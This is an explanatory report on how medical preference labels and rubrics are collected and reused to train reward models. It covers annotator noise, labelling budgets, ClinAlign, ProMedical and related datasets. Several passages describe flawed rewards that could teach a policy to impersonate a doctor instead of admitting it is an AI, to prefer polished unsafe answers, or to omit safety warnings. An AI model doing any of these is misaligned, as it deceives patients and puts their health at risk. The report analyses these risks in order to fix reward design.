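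Disagreement is also a poor measure of a specialist's value. If a specialist notices a dangerous dose that a general practitioner overlooked, the specialist's better label increases the measured disagreement. Even a perfect record of specialties would not have solved this problem.

In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, specialists in fields such as surgery, paediatrics and internal medicine rated ChatGPT's answers to questions from their own field, and their scores did not differ significantly between fields. Every rater had a matching specialty, so this study can't show whether matching affects the ratings either.

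The German study gives a hint that matching doctors to the subject helps, because the number of errors they reported in ChatGPT's replies followed their closeness to the subject better than their years of practice. All 70 questions were about clinical pharmacology, and the doctor who reported the most errors was a specialist in that field with 23 years' experience. The newest doctor was training in internal medicine and clinical toxicology, which is closely related to pharmacology, and reported more errors than the colleague with four years in internal medicine alone. Three doctors are too few to establish the point, but it fits with the gastroenterologist in *Think Like a Doctor*, who was mostly undecided about scenarios outside gastroenterology.

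To test this properly, researchers would put known errors into answers from several fields and give every answer to doctors from inside and outside its field. Until somebody does, it is reasonable to save specialists for questions that a general doctor would refer to them, since most questions from patients don't need a specialist.

### Which judgements patients should make

Patients are well qualified to judge whether an answer is clear, kind and useful, because they have to understand it and act on it. Doctors are poor judges of this because they already know what the terms mean. In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), experts rated answers for accuracy, style and precision, while patients rated trust, comprehension and emotional tone. Experts gave the answers attributed to physicians a perfect 5 on all three scales, but patients gave them 2.5 for trust, 2.1 for comprehension and 2.3 for tone.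 The experts' scores for these answers did not vary, which suggests that the answers served as the standard for the others. Even so, the patients' scores show that a medically accepted answer can serve patients poorly.

Patients can also help write better answers. In Yan and colleagues' handbook, patients helped doctors write a section of 20 replies, mainly about emotional problems. ChatGPT did significantly worse than the handbook on that section, though not overall.

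Projects already divide other work by the knowledge it requires. In *Quality of Answers of Generative Large Language Models Versus Peer Users* (He, Bhasuran and colleagues, 2024), three premedical students marked whether each of 500 online questions was about interpreting a laboratory test. The researchers trained classifiers on these labels to find such questions among 12,975. Primary care doctors then helped choose 53 clear and varied ones, and five people with medical degrees or clinical jobs judged the answers to only seven of them.

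The same division would work for the patient with a stomach ache:

| Judgement | Suitable annotator |
|---|---|
| Is the message about a symptom or about booking an appointment? | Student or lay person |
| Can the patient tell from the answer when to go to hospital? | Patient |
| Do fifteen questions in a row feel like too many? | Patient |
| Is pain that settles in the lower right of the belly harmless? | Any doctor |
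| Does the advice change if the patient takes drugs after a kidney transplant? | Kidney specialist or clinical pharmacologist |

The developer then has to combine the judgments so that a friendly tone can't make up for a medical mistake. ProMedical, by Geng and colleagues, uses a suitable order. It compares two answers first on safety violations, then on medical quality, and considers extra merits such as empathy only if the answers tie on both. Physicians judged all three in that study, but patients could judge the extra merits instead without any risk that Draft D would win because of its tone.

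Clarity doesn't quite belong at the end of the list, because a patient who misreads a correct warning may stay at home with appendicitis. It is therefore safer to ask patients what they would do after reading an answer than how clear they found it. A doctor can then check whether their plan is safe.

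## Should a labelling budget buy more questions or more opinions on each?

With enough money for 3,000 judgements, a project can label 3,000 questions once or 1,000 questions three times. For training a reward model, labelling more questions is usually better, because mistakes can average out across many similar questions. Repeated labels are worth buying for test sets and when questions are expensive to prepare.

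### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Suppose annotators who made no mistakes would prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, but a share e of their labels comes out reversed at random. The recorded labels then favour A with probability

q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) uses this formula to estimate how many labels in a dataset are wrong. If a fraction e of the labels are wrong, A's lead over an even split shrinks from p − ½ to (1 − 2e)(p − ½). The physicians in ClinAlign agreed on about 70% of pairs, as we would expect if each were right 82% of the time. That would make e equal to 0.18 and the factor 1 − 2e equal to 0.64. If half the labels were wrong, the factor would be zero and the labels would be useless.

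Random errors preserve the order of the answers but shrink the gaps between their rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, errors at this rate reduce a true gap of 1 to 0.6 and a true gap of 3 to 1.3. The resulting gap can't exceed 1.5, however dangerous the worse answer is. This fits the experiments in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), where randomly flipping labels changed reward models' confidence but, up to a point, not their accuracy.

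A smaller lead takes more labels to detect. If 60% of careful annotators prefer A, its lead over B is 20 percentage points, and about 100 labels are enough to make that lead twice its standard error. If 18% of labels are reversed, the lead falls to 12.8 points and the same certainty takes about 240 labels. Random error falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so for close comparisons, reversing a share e of the labels multiplies the number needed by 1/(1 − 2e)², or 2.4 here. In practice, those labels come from many similar pairs rather than one.

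Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, prove a limit of the same form for a simplified language model. The trained policy falls short of the best one by at most an amount proportional to

1/(1 − 2e) × √(d/n)

where n is the number of pairs and d the number of parameters being trained. To hold this limit steady as errors increase, n has to grow as 1/(1 − 2e)². They also propose a corrected loss for each pair:

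[(1 − e) × loss for the recorded label − e × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2e)

With e at 0.18, this is 1.28 times the usual loss minus 0.28 times the loss for the opposite label. On average it equals the loss on error-free labels, so it undoes the compression. The developer still has to pay for the extra data and either know e or find a good value by trial.

### Three questions or three opinions

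If a label that is always correct is worth 1, a label from a doctor who is right 82% of the time is worth 0.64², or 0.41. Three such doctors voting on the same question produce a correct majority more often:

0.82³ + 3 × 0.82² × 0.18 = 0.914

With three labels per question, the factor 1 − 2e rises to 0.83, so the majority label is worth 0.83², or 0.69, of a perfect label. Three questions labelled once are together worth 3 × 0.41 = 1.23 perfect labels, about 1.8 times as much. With 3,000 judgements, a project gets the equivalent of about 1,230 perfect labels by labelling each question once and 690 by labelling each question three times.

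*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) reaches a similar conclusion with a more cautious calculation. It proves an upper limit on a classifier's error, and labelling each example once is best by that measure if annotators are right at least 82.5% of the time and new examples cost almost nothing. ClinAlign's estimated 82% is just below that threshold, but in the paper's experiments labelling once was best even with much worse annotators, including in a test on images where four in five simulated annotators guessed at random.

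That result depended on the training method. Khetan and colleagues' algorithm compares each annotator's labels with the model's own predictions and gives less weight to annotators who appear to be guessing. With a standard method that could not do this, collecting five labels per image instead of one helped. A medical project that labels each question once should therefore record which doctor gave each label, and have each doctor label enough questions to estimate their reliability.

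*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) used labels of emotions in conversations to simulate 15 budgets for predicting how a panel of annotators would vote. Here too, spreading labels evenly over the items beat concentrating them on fewer items at every budget, and the difference was significant at 14 of them.

More questions help only if they add something new. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a family of general reward models, reports almost no gain from adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs to a small starting set, but steady gains when the pairs were selected and checked. *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023), a study of object detection, found that adding images to one dataset soon hardly helped, so labelling the same images repeatedly instead did little harm. This still required a training method that used the separate labels.

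### When questions are expensive to prepare

The 1.8 advantage assumes that questions are free. Suppose preparing one costs c times as much as a label. A question labelled once then costs c + 1 and yields 0.41, while a question labelled three times costs c + 3 and yields 0.69. Three labels are the better purchase when

0.69 / (c + 3) > 0.41 / (c + 1)

which, before rounding, means that c is greater than 1.95. So repeated labels win once a question costs about twice as much to prepare as to label.

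A project can lower this threshold by asking for a third opinion only when the first two doctors disagree. The result is the same as a majority of three, because a third vote can't overturn two matching ones. At 82% accuracy, two doctors disagree on 29.5% of questions, so each question needs an average of 2.3 labels instead of three, and the method is better than labelling each question once when c is above 0.91.

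| Accuracy of each doctor | Break-even cost, always three labels | Break-even cost, third label only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.7 labels | 0.2 labels |
| 70% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 82% | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 90% | 4.1 | 2.0 |

Preparation includes finding or writing the patient's question, removing personal details and generating the answers. ClinAlign took its pairs from public collections, so its preparation costs were low and, by this calculation, one label per pair would have been the better choice. Its 21,102 preference labels could then have covered three times as many pairs, though the team would not have learned how often its physicians agreed. Hisada and colleagues' plan for their Japanese test allowed as much time for adapting a case as for two reviews, which is roughly the ratio at which repeated opinions become worthwhile.

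### Where the assumptions fail

These calculations assume that every question has a correct answer, that doctors make mistakes independently and that all questions are equally hard. The evidence on disputed medical answers contradicts all three assumptions.

In HealthBench, physicians disagreed about twice as often when a conversation lacked context as when nothing was uncertain, so some questions are harder to judge than others. That can make repeated labels far less useful. Suppose doctors are right 98% of the time on 43% of questions and can only guess on the other 57%. Two doctors would still agree 70% of the time and three would be unanimous on 55% of questions, which matches the votes in ClinAlign. But each doctor would be right only 70.6% of the time, and a majority of three would raise that to just 71.4%, because a majority of three guesses is no more accurate than one guess. We can't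 tell from agreement rates alone whether a project's questions are about equally hard or split like this.

Noise also tends to concentrate in particular pairs of answers. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates annotators who mislabel close pairs more often than clear ones, and calls this more realistic than equal error rates. Confusing two nearly equal answers does little harm in general conversation, but two medical answers can look almost the same and differ in one dangerous sentence, as Drafts B and D do in the stomach-ache example.

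Doctors can also share a mistake, such as overlooking the false reassurance in Draft D. Correcting it takes a different kind of annotator, or a rubric that draws attention to the reassurance, rather than more questions or more doctors' opinions on each.

When doctors apply different standards, as the psychiatrists rating mental-health answers did, there may be no single correct label. The majority vote of a three-doctor panel then depends mostly on which standard most of the panel happened to use. Extra opinions are still useful in these cases because they show how much doctors disagree.

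### What to do with a two-to-one vote

A project that has paid for three opinions can use the majority label, keep the share of votes, ask another doctor to adjudicate, or discard the pair. The table shows the value of each option under the earlier assumptions, with doctors who are right 82% of the time.

| Method | Labels per question | Accuracy of the final labels | Value per 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
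| One doctor | 1 | 82% | 41 |
| Majority of three | 3 | 91% | 23 |
| Three votes, with splits given less weight | 3 | – | 24 |
| Three votes, with splits discarded | 3 | 99% | 18 |
| Two votes, with a third after a disagreement | 2.3 | 91% | 30 |

Discarding questions on which annotators split gives the cleanest labels but the worst value, because it loses 44% of the questions. It also leaves a reward model with few examples of hard choices. Nvidia's public dataset HelpSteer2 left out pairs on which annotators disagreed strongly.

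*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes using the share of votes as a soft label. The loss for a pair with share s in favour of A is

loss = −s × log P(A preferred) − (1 − s) × log P(B preferred)

The right soft label for a two-to-one vote depends on why the doctors disagreed. If two-thirds of all doctors prefer A, s should be 2/3, and the best-fitting gap in reward is 0.7. If the dissenting vote is a random mistake, it cancels one of the others and leaves the equivalent of a single vote, which is correct 82% of the time, so the gap should be 1.5. Three votes are also only a rough guide to wider opinion, since a panel of three would be unanimous a quarter of the time even if the profession were evenly split.

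A labelling project also has to decide whose votes count. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) builds soft labels for MultiPref, a general preference dataset, by pooling ordinary and expert annotators' votes and counting a tie as half a vote for each side. If a medical project did the same, two annotators who missed a dangerous dose could outvote a specialist who spotted it.

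Adjudication helps only if the adjudicator is more accurate than the people who disagreed. Under these assumptions, the majority in a two-to-one split is right 82% of the time, so an equally accurate adjudicator who decides alone adds nothing. Even an infallible adjudicator who settled disagreements between two doctors, and charged no more than they did, would raise the value only to 38 per 100 labels, below the 41 from labelling each question once.

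A third vote doesn't always resolve disagreement either. When a question had an unresolved answer, Philipp and colleagues had another physician mark all five of its answers, including any already settled. This settled most of the unresolved answers but turned 120 previously settled ones into ties.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared reward models trained on majority labels with reward models trained on separate votes, using general questions. Each pair of responses had three to five annotators. Training on every vote as a separate example has the same effect as using a soft label, except that pairs with more votes get more weight.

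| Training labels | Accuracy on MultiPref | Accuracy on HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| Every annotator's vote | 64.8% | 67.8% |
| Every vote, with a model that also predicts disagreement | 66.4% | 68.4% |

With 500 test pairs from each dataset, these differences could easily be due to chance. The choice of labels had more effect on confidence. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, the model trained on majority labels gave its preferred answer an average probability of 79%, compared with 67% for the model trained on every vote.

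The model in the last row predicts an average reward for each answer and how much people's opinions of it vary. It was somewhat better at recognising divisive pairs, with an AUC of 0.615 on MultiPref. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen divisive pair above a randomly chosen undisputed one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the two ordinary models scored below that. Zhang and colleagues traced most disagreements to matters such as length, style and unclear questions. Errors played a part in 14% of cases in one dataset and 24% in the other, but those shares could be quite different for medical answers.

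### Doctors' exam answers in MedEvalArena

One medical benchmark appears to show a large gain from extra opinions. In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026), five physicians answered 90 multiple-choice exam questions that language models had written. Accuracy was 73% on the 30 questions answered by one physician and 92% on the 60 answered by two, with a third settling disagreements.

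These figures measure how often the physicians' own answers matched the answer key, not how well physicians judge a chatbot's answers. The two groups also contained different questions, and the margins of error (56% to 86% and 82% to 96%) overlap.

The 60 shared questions allow a fairer comparison. The two physicians disagreed on 19 of them. If agreement means that both were right or both were wrong, the published statistics imply that each physician was right about 76% of the time on average and that the third physician's answer matched the answer key in all 19 disputes. The extra opinions therefore raised accuracy from 76% to 92%. About 85% would be expected if the physicians' errors were independent, so the third physicians may have been lucky. The result supports asking for another opinion when a question has a definite answer, but these were exam questions, which are chosen to have one.

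### Sending doctors only the doubtful cases

Another way to save money is to let a language model label everything and ask people to check the labels most likely to be wrong. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model on the language model's labels, then ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model supports each label. Strong support suggests that the label is right. If the reward model strongly favours the other answer, the method reverses the label automatically. People check the uncertain pairs in between. The process then repeats with a new reward model trained on the corrected data.

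The team tested this on general conversations and summaries of Reddit posts, using the datasets' existing preference labels as the human judgements. On the conversations, accuracy rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6% once 6% of the pairs had human labels. On the summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with 7%. Checking the same number of randomly chosen pairs helped much less. If 7% were also enough for ProMedical's 52,000 training questions, doctors would need to compare 3,640 pairs.

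Besides choosing the right pairs, Xu and colleagues repeated the human labels several times in the training data and left out many doubtful machine labels. Without these last two steps, five rounds of human checking raised accuracy on the conversations from 75.0% to only 75.8%, compared with 87.7% for the full method.

The danger in medicine is a mistake the language model makes consistently. If it labels thorough-looking answers like Draft D as better throughout the dataset, the reward model learns the same pattern and strongly supports the wrong labels, so those pairs look safe. Xu and colleagues check a sample of strongly supported labels amounting to less than 0.1% of the data, which could easily miss a rare clinical error. A medical project would need a larger random sample, preferably with extra cases from high-risk subjects.

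Predicting where doctors will disagree is harder. On HealthBench, Borgohain and Mariathas reached an AUC of only 0.58 using surface features such as answer length. If the predicted scores follow bell curves, sending the riskiest fifth of cases to extra doctors would catch about 27% of the disputes, compared with 20% for a random fifth. A study they cite reached 0.78 on eye photographs of people with diabetes, perhaps because some images are visibly harder to grade.

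Choosing examples by a model's uncertainty doesn't reliably help either. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, trained classifiers to find hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. They tried four ways of selecting up to 530 comments for labelling, two of them based on the classifier's uncertainty, and none reliably beat random selection.

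*Minority Reports* (2025) predicts which annotators are likely to be outvoted on which tasks and cancels those assignments before the work is done. This saves money on simple image labels, where the outvoted annotator is usually wrong. On a medical panel, it could remove the one specialist who would have noticed a problem the others missed.

### Why test sets need more opinions

A reward model can average out random errors in its training labels, but errors in a test set go straight into the score. Suppose a model picks the correct answer in 95% of pairs and the test labels are right 82% of the time. If their errors are independent, the model's measured accuracy is

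0.95 × 0.82 + 0.05 × 0.18 = 0.79

A perfect model would score 82%. Adding thousands of questions would make the 79% more precise but bring it no closer to 95%. With majority labels from three doctors, the 95%-accurate model would score 87%. Extra questions are still useful if the only aim is to rank two models, as long as neither shares the doctors' mistakes, because a model that has learned those mistakes can outscore a better one.

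Test sets are also small, and developers reuse them for many models, which spreads the cost of extra opinions. Hakimi and colleagues accordingly bought one label for each of 3,800 training comments but three to six for each of 1,200 evaluation comments. The evaluation set took 4,350 labels in total, more than the training set.

The extra labels can be spread unevenly. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) gives a method for choosing which comparisons people should label to rank models with the narrowest margin of error. The method is more likely to select comparisons on which people tend to disagree and those that most affect the ranking. Selection remains random with known probabilities, so the analysis can correct for the uneven sampling.

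Hakimi and colleagues also checked whether their majority labels were good enough to serve as the standard. An independent expert labelled 120 of the evaluation comments without seeing the earlier votes and agreed with the majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the annotators had been unanimous.

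## How do datasets stretch a few thousand expert judgements over a whole training run?

Doctors can't score every answer in a training run, so dataset builders extend the doctors' work to questions the doctors never saw. In the simplest design, a model learns to imitate the doctors' scores. Other projects reuse the doctors' criteria, their corrections to model-written rubrics, or a flowchart of how a consultation should go.

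### 500 scored questions and 15,500 predictions

Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MedGUIDE*, needed to select the good questions from a set of 16,000 multiple-choice questions about cancer treatment. Language models had written the questions from 55 decision trees in American cancer guidelines. Six experts rated 500 randomly chosen questions from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as whether the patient was realistic and whether the official answer was correct. The team trained a reward model on these 2,500 ratings and used it to rate the other 15,500 questions, which produced 31 predicted ratings for each human one.

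Four general-purpose language models rated five further qualities, such as clarity. The team kept a question only if all ten ratings were above 2 and their average was above 3, which left 7,747 questions. The team used the ratings to filter questions for a test, and the reward model never scored answers from a model being trained, but a training project could use the same arrangement.

The experts were less qualified than the word "expert" suggests. The guidelines are for cancer specialists, but one expert was a third-year medical student and the other five came from university programmes in biology, bioengineering or public health. Each question received only one rating per quality, so agreement between the experts can't be measured.

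The reward model's predictions had a mean squared error of 0.28, so they were typically off by about half a point. How good that is depends on how much the ratings varied. If 80% of the ratings were 5 and the rest were 4, always predicting the average would give a mean squared error of only 0.16.

A reward model also inherits the gaps in what the experts looked for. Both sample questions printed in the paper give away the answer. One describes a boy who has finished treatment for bone cancer and ends by asking whether his doctors should consider irradiating the whole lung. The correct option is to consider whole lung irradiation. None of the ten qualities covers this fault, so the experts had no reason to mark it down, and their ratings gave a reward model no basis for penalising it.

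### From physicians' votes to 119 principles

ClinAlign reuses grading criteria rather than scores. Lyu and colleagues began with 103,575 questions from public collections, each with two answers, and used the language model GPT-5.1 to pick out the 7,034 medical ones. Three doctors voted on each pair of answers. GPT-5.1 then drafted a rubric from the question, both answers and the majority choice, and two doctors revised it until they agreed.

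At this stage, each rubric still applied to a single question. To make the criteria reusable, the team and its physicians sorted medical questions by urgency, by how much information was missing, by whether the user was a professional, and by 21 kinds of task. Within each category, software grouped similar criteria and GPT-5.1 summarised each group of about 60 in one sentence. The process repeated until about five candidates were left, and physicians edited the candidates into the final 119 principles. The original rubrics contained between 49,000 and 141,000 criteria, so each principle replaces at least 400 on average.

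For a new question, GPT-5.1 chooses the categories, looks up their principles and turns them into 7 to 20 specific criteria. The first message about the stomach ache would probably count as "conditionally emergent", because nobody can rule out a serious cause without more details. One principle for such cases is to explain calmly that the problem might be serious and to specify when and where to get care. GPT-5.1 might turn this into a criterion that the answer should send the patient to hospital if the pain settles in the lower right of the belly. Draft D would fail this criterion because it calls that pain nothing to worry about.

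The principle doesn't mention appendicitis, so GPT-5.1 has to supply the medical fact. If it wrongly classifies the message as non-urgent, it won't retrieve the principle, and Draft D may pass. Lyu and colleagues used this method to write rubrics for 16,872 new questions, and they don't report having doctors check those rubrics. Each question drew on 22.9 principles on average, so the average principle helped shape about 3,250 rubrics.

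*Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) went further and condensed HealthBench's physician-written criteria for tasks involving health data into 29. For example, it merged many criteria against inventing a test result or a symptom into one about staying faithful to the evidence. Two experts checked 500 of the software's groupings, a tenth of the total, and agreed on 95%.

Many of the 29 criteria don't apply to a given question. For example, a rule about the layout of clinical notes doesn't help in judging advice on a headache. Applying all 29 adds noise to the reward, so a language model rates each criterion's relevance to the question and keeps only the relevant ones. Its choices matched human rubrics 83% of the time. Yang and colleagues report that models trained this way were competitive with models trained on the physicians' original rubrics.

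### ClinAlign's scores

The table shows how Lyu and colleagues' models scored on HealthBench and on HealthBench-Hard, a set of its harder questions. The scores are useful for comparing training methods, but they don't show what the best current models can do.

| Model and training rubrics | HealthBench-Hard | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, before training | 5.2% | 40.6% |
| – with GPT-5.1's drafts | 21.2% | 46.9% |
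| – with physician-corrected rubrics | 22.9% | 51.0% |
| – with rubrics from principles, same questions | 24.4% | 51.1% |
| – with rubrics from principles, 16,872 more questions | 27.2% | 52.9% |
| 30 billion parameters, before training | 15.0% | 46.8% |
| – with rubrics from principles, 16,872 more questions | 33.4% | 59.5% |

The small model gained 17.7 points on the hard questions with physician-corrected rubrics, and the large model gained 18.4 with the full method. The 0.7-point difference doesn't measure what the full method adds, because the large model had a much higher starting score, more than three times as many training questions and a different kind of rubric. Nobody trained the large model on the physician-corrected rubrics alone, so we can't tell how much of its gain came from each difference.

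The small model offers a fairer comparison, in which GPT-5.1's drafts produced 16.0 of the 17.7 points and the doctors' corrections added the other 1.7. On the whole of HealthBench, the corrections added 4.1 points. But the drafts also depended on doctors, because GPT-5.1 had access to which answer the physicians had preferred. The 16.0 points therefore don't measure what a model can achieve without doctors.

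But on the safety and ethics questions of LLMEval-Med, another medical test, the score fell from 85.3 with the draft rubrics to 81.7 with the corrected ones. The paper gives one score for each method and no margins of error, so a difference of a few points in either direction could be due to chance.

Replacing the doctor-corrected rubrics with rubrics derived from principles caused no visible loss on HealthBench. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to broader coverage, since principles combine requirements from many similar questions. HealthBench may also suit the method, because its themes include emergency referrals, responding under uncertainty and adjusting to the user's expertise, which closely resemble three of ClinAlign's four ways of sorting questions. A test of unusual drug interactions might have favoured the rubrics that doctors had corrected one by one.

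Adding 16,872 questions raised the small model's score on the hard set by another 2.8 points. In a separate experiment with fixed compute, the score rose steadily as the number of different questions grew from 1,000 to 20,000, with the largest gains up to 5,000. This supports spending the budget on more questions. The reason the main runs improved is less clear, because the team trained with batches of 64 and usually stopped within 20 steps. If each batch contained 64 questions, the model usually saw at most 1,280, less than a fifth of the original set alone.

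### ProMedical's correction loop

In ProMedical, the doctors' corrections guide the model that writes the rubrics. Geng and colleagues reduced 823,703 questions from nine public datasets to 51,990 by removing near-duplicates and questions that were too easy or too hard. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a rubric for each remaining question, using a prompt that contained instructions from experts and a few example rubrics.

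Medical professionals checked 500 rubrics at a time and corrected factual errors and omissions. The corrected rubrics then joined the examples in Gemini's prompt for the next batch. The prompt's examples improved each time, so a single correction could improve thousands of later rubrics without any change to Gemini itself.

By the end, 96.4% of rubrics passed a strict expert review. If that rate holds for the whole dataset, about 1,900 rubrics still contain a fault. A second model, GPT-4.1, used the rubrics to mark the answers in the dataset, and its labels matched the experts' 93.2% of the time. The paper doesn't give the number of batches.

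### A veto that punished honesty

ProMedical's safety veto comes from the last term in the reward for each answer:

reward = min(quality + α × bonuses, 1 + β) − λ × violations

Quality runs from 0 to 1, α sets the value of a bonus for a merit such as empathy, and β is the most that bonuses can add to a perfect quality score. The penalty λ must be at least 1 + β. Suppose α is 0.1, β is 0.2 and λ is 1.2. If Draft D scores 0.9 for quality and gets three bonuses, it reaches the maximum of 1.2, but the penalty for its false reassurance reduces the reward to 0. A dull, safe answer with a quality score of 0.5 and no bonuses gets a higher reward of 0.5.

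The veto is weaker inside GRPO. If all eight answers in a group contain the same violation, they all lose 1.2, so the penalty cancels out and the algorithm makes the most polished unsafe answer more likely.

A veto also does harm if the rubric forbids the wrong thing. In one of Geng and colleagues' examples, a user's 83-year-old aunt had just been diagnosed with liver cancer. The user asked what to expect from her first appointment with a cancer specialist and whether chemotherapy was possible. The message opened with "If you are a doctor, please answer the medical questions". The answer was sympathetic and useful, and it included a statement that it came from an AI and not a doctor.

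Gemini's rubric treated this as a safety violation. It required the answer to be written explicitly as a physician, so admitting to being an AI triggered the veto. With the numbers above, an honest answer with a quality score of 0.9 would get a reward of −0.3, while a mediocre one written as if by a doctor would get 0.5, so the policy would learn to impersonate doctors.

The expert who reviewed the rubric objected that the user wanted a professional tone, which an AI can adopt without lying about what it is. The team split the requirement into an ordinary criterion for a professional and compassionate tone and a safety check against impersonating a clinician, and the same answer now passed both.

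The user's opening sentence reads like a stock instruction placed in front of many questions. If so, Gemini could have written the same mistaken veto many times. The corrected rubric helps prevent this in later batches, but rubrics Gemini has already written keep the mistake unless the team regenerates them.

### A separate label for each criterion

ProMedical also gets more than one label from each pair of answers. Its reward model receives a single criterion with the question and predicts which answer is better on that criterion. Draft D might win on thoroughness and lose on safety, whereas an overall label would show only that it lost. In the test set, the physicians' work on 795 pairs produced 5,505 single-criterion comparisons, after the team removed criteria on which the two answers were equal.

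To find out whether the criteria helped, Geng and colleagues trained a version of the reward model without them, which gave each answer one overall score. Accuracy at choosing the better answer fell from 88.50% with the criteria to 83.15% without them, and accuracy on safety fell further, from 90.26% to 81.33%. Geng and colleagues conclude that a reward model without criteria confuses safe answers with fluent ones.

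The drop may be 3.4 points rather than 5.35. The larger figure is measured from an overall accuracy of 88.50%, but in the paper's main results the same reward model has an overall accuracy of 86.55%, and 88.50 is its safety score on single answers. One of the figures may be in the wrong column.

To measure what the safety rules contribute, the team tested two other versions of the model. Accuracy on safety was 82.65% with an ordinary weighted penalty in place of the veto, and 79.20% without the safety examples in training. Accuracy on medical quality hardly changed in either version, so training the model to judge medical quality did not also train it to judge safety. The safety figures come from only 230 comparisons and could be off by four or five points.

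Even the full reward model detected only 86.8% of safety violations, and 8.5% of its flags were false alarms. The formula guarantees that a violation outweighs every merit only when the reward model detects the violation.

### Flowcharts of a consultation

A flowchart can cover many kinds of dialogue because it describes the order of a consultation whatever the disease. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observed in *Integrating Physician Diagnostic Logic into Large Language Models* that medical chatbots tended either to diagnose too early or to keep asking questions without reaching a diagnosis. They suspected that the training data mixed two conflicting habits, since some doctors gather all the information first and others suggest a diagnosis early and then test it. Their flowchart gives the model a single procedure to follow.

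The team turned the flowchart into six rules, three for goals and three for constraints on how to reach them. Annotators scored 2,400 excerpts from online consultations 0, 1 or 2 for how well the doctor had followed a rule, with at least three people scoring each. The team then trained a model on 1,800 of these excerpts to do the scoring.

To make preference pairs, the team had ChatGPT write an alternative to one of the doctor's replies in each of 4,000 real dialogues, and a possible continuation. The scoring model rated both versions, including the next few turns, and the higher-rated reply became the preferred one for DPO.

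In a later version of the method, a goal's weight falls from 1 to 0.1 if the doctor has skipped an earlier goal. Suppose the first goal is to collect the symptoms and the next is to reach a diagnosis. Draft C, which immediately diagnoses gastroenteritis, gets 0 for the first goal and 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 for the second. Draft A, which asks about the pain, gets 2 for the first goal, so it scores far higher than C even if C's diagnosis is right.

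The team tested the trained models on 72 simulated patients, and two doctors marked the conversations against a checklist. The score for correct diagnosis rose from 39.1% to 56.7%, and for identifying key symptoms from 10.8% to 24.1%. With 72 patients, each diagnosis figure could be off by about 11 points, but a second base model improved by a similar amount.

The follow-up paper, *Exploring LLM-based Data Annotation Strategies for Medical Dialogue Preference Alignment* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), needed far fewer human labels. It gave GPT-4 five hand-made examples for each of six rules. On 600 test excerpts, GPT-4 performed about as well as a model trained on 1,800 labels. Thirty examples were therefore enough to score both replies in 4,000 dialogues on all six rules, at least 48,000 scores in total.

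A fixed procedure works less well when patients also ask their own questions. On one set of real conversations, the model trained with the flowchart covered less of what the doctors had said than a model trained on GPT-4's preferences without any rules. GPT-4 also judged this comparison, which may have favoured the model trained on its preferences.

Dou and colleagues then had GPT-4 write a new plan for each patient, without expert help, and the diagnosis score reached 67.5%. The training data also changed. When neither reply fitted the plan, which happened in about 60% of cases, GPT-4 wrote a better one and added it.

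### What the designs save and what they risk

The projects measure expert work differently, so the table includes two estimates. One assumes an expert takes three minutes to rate a MedGUIDE question, and the other keeps the earlier assumption of ten minutes per ProMedical rubric.

| Design | Expert work | What the project reuses | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: seed scores | 500 questions, about 25 hours | A model's imitation of the scores | 15,500 more questions |
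| Lyu and colleagues: principles | 632 hours on 7,034 questions, plus time on the principles | 119 principles | 16,872 more questions |
| Geng and colleagues: correction loop | About 83 hours per batch of 500 | Corrected rubrics, as examples | 51,990 questions |
| Dou and colleagues: flowchart | Six rules and 30 examples, hours not given | The rules | 4,000 dialogues |

The flowchart needs the least expert labelling, but it has the least medical content. It can teach a model to ask before diagnosing, but not which drugs are dangerous after a kidney transplant. ClinAlign's doctors did far more work, producing 7,034 checked rubrics as well as the principles.

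These designs can all miss rare cases. If a condition appears in one question in a thousand, a random sample of 500 has a 39% chance of including it. MedGUIDE's experts saw about nine questions per decision tree, so they may never have seen some less common branches. In ClinAlign, a warning that appears in only three or four rubrics is likely to be lost when GPT-5.1 summarises 60 criteria in a sentence. Doctors can sometimes spot such gaps. ClinAlign's physicians added a category for advice before and after operations, which the model's groupings had underrepresented even though patients often asked about it.

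ProMedical is more likely to cover rare dangers, because Gemini writes each rubric for a particular question and can include such dangers if its training covered them. Geng and colleagues also gave Gemini medical literature and guidelines to consult, which raised the reward model's accuracy on another medical preference dataset from 83.60% to 84.28%. That gain is small, but an average over mostly common questions would barely change even if accuracy on rare ones improved.

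Reuse also spreads mistakes to more questions. If a doctor approves a bad criterion in one of ClinAlign's original rubrics, it affects one question, and thousands of other rubrics dilute the error. But a bad principle affects about 3,250 questions in the same way, so more data won't average it out. If six of the 119 principles were flawed and each question drew 23 at random, 73% of the new questions would have at least one flawed principle.

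Such a flaw can occur in a principle that looks medically harmless. One of ClinAlign's principles for lay users is to follow their instructions on length and scope and avoid unnecessary digressions. This is usually good advice, but if someone with a stomach ache asks only which painkiller to take, a strict grader could treat a warning about appendicitis as a digression. Because the principle applies to lay users in general, the policy could learn to leave out unrequested warnings across the whole dataset.

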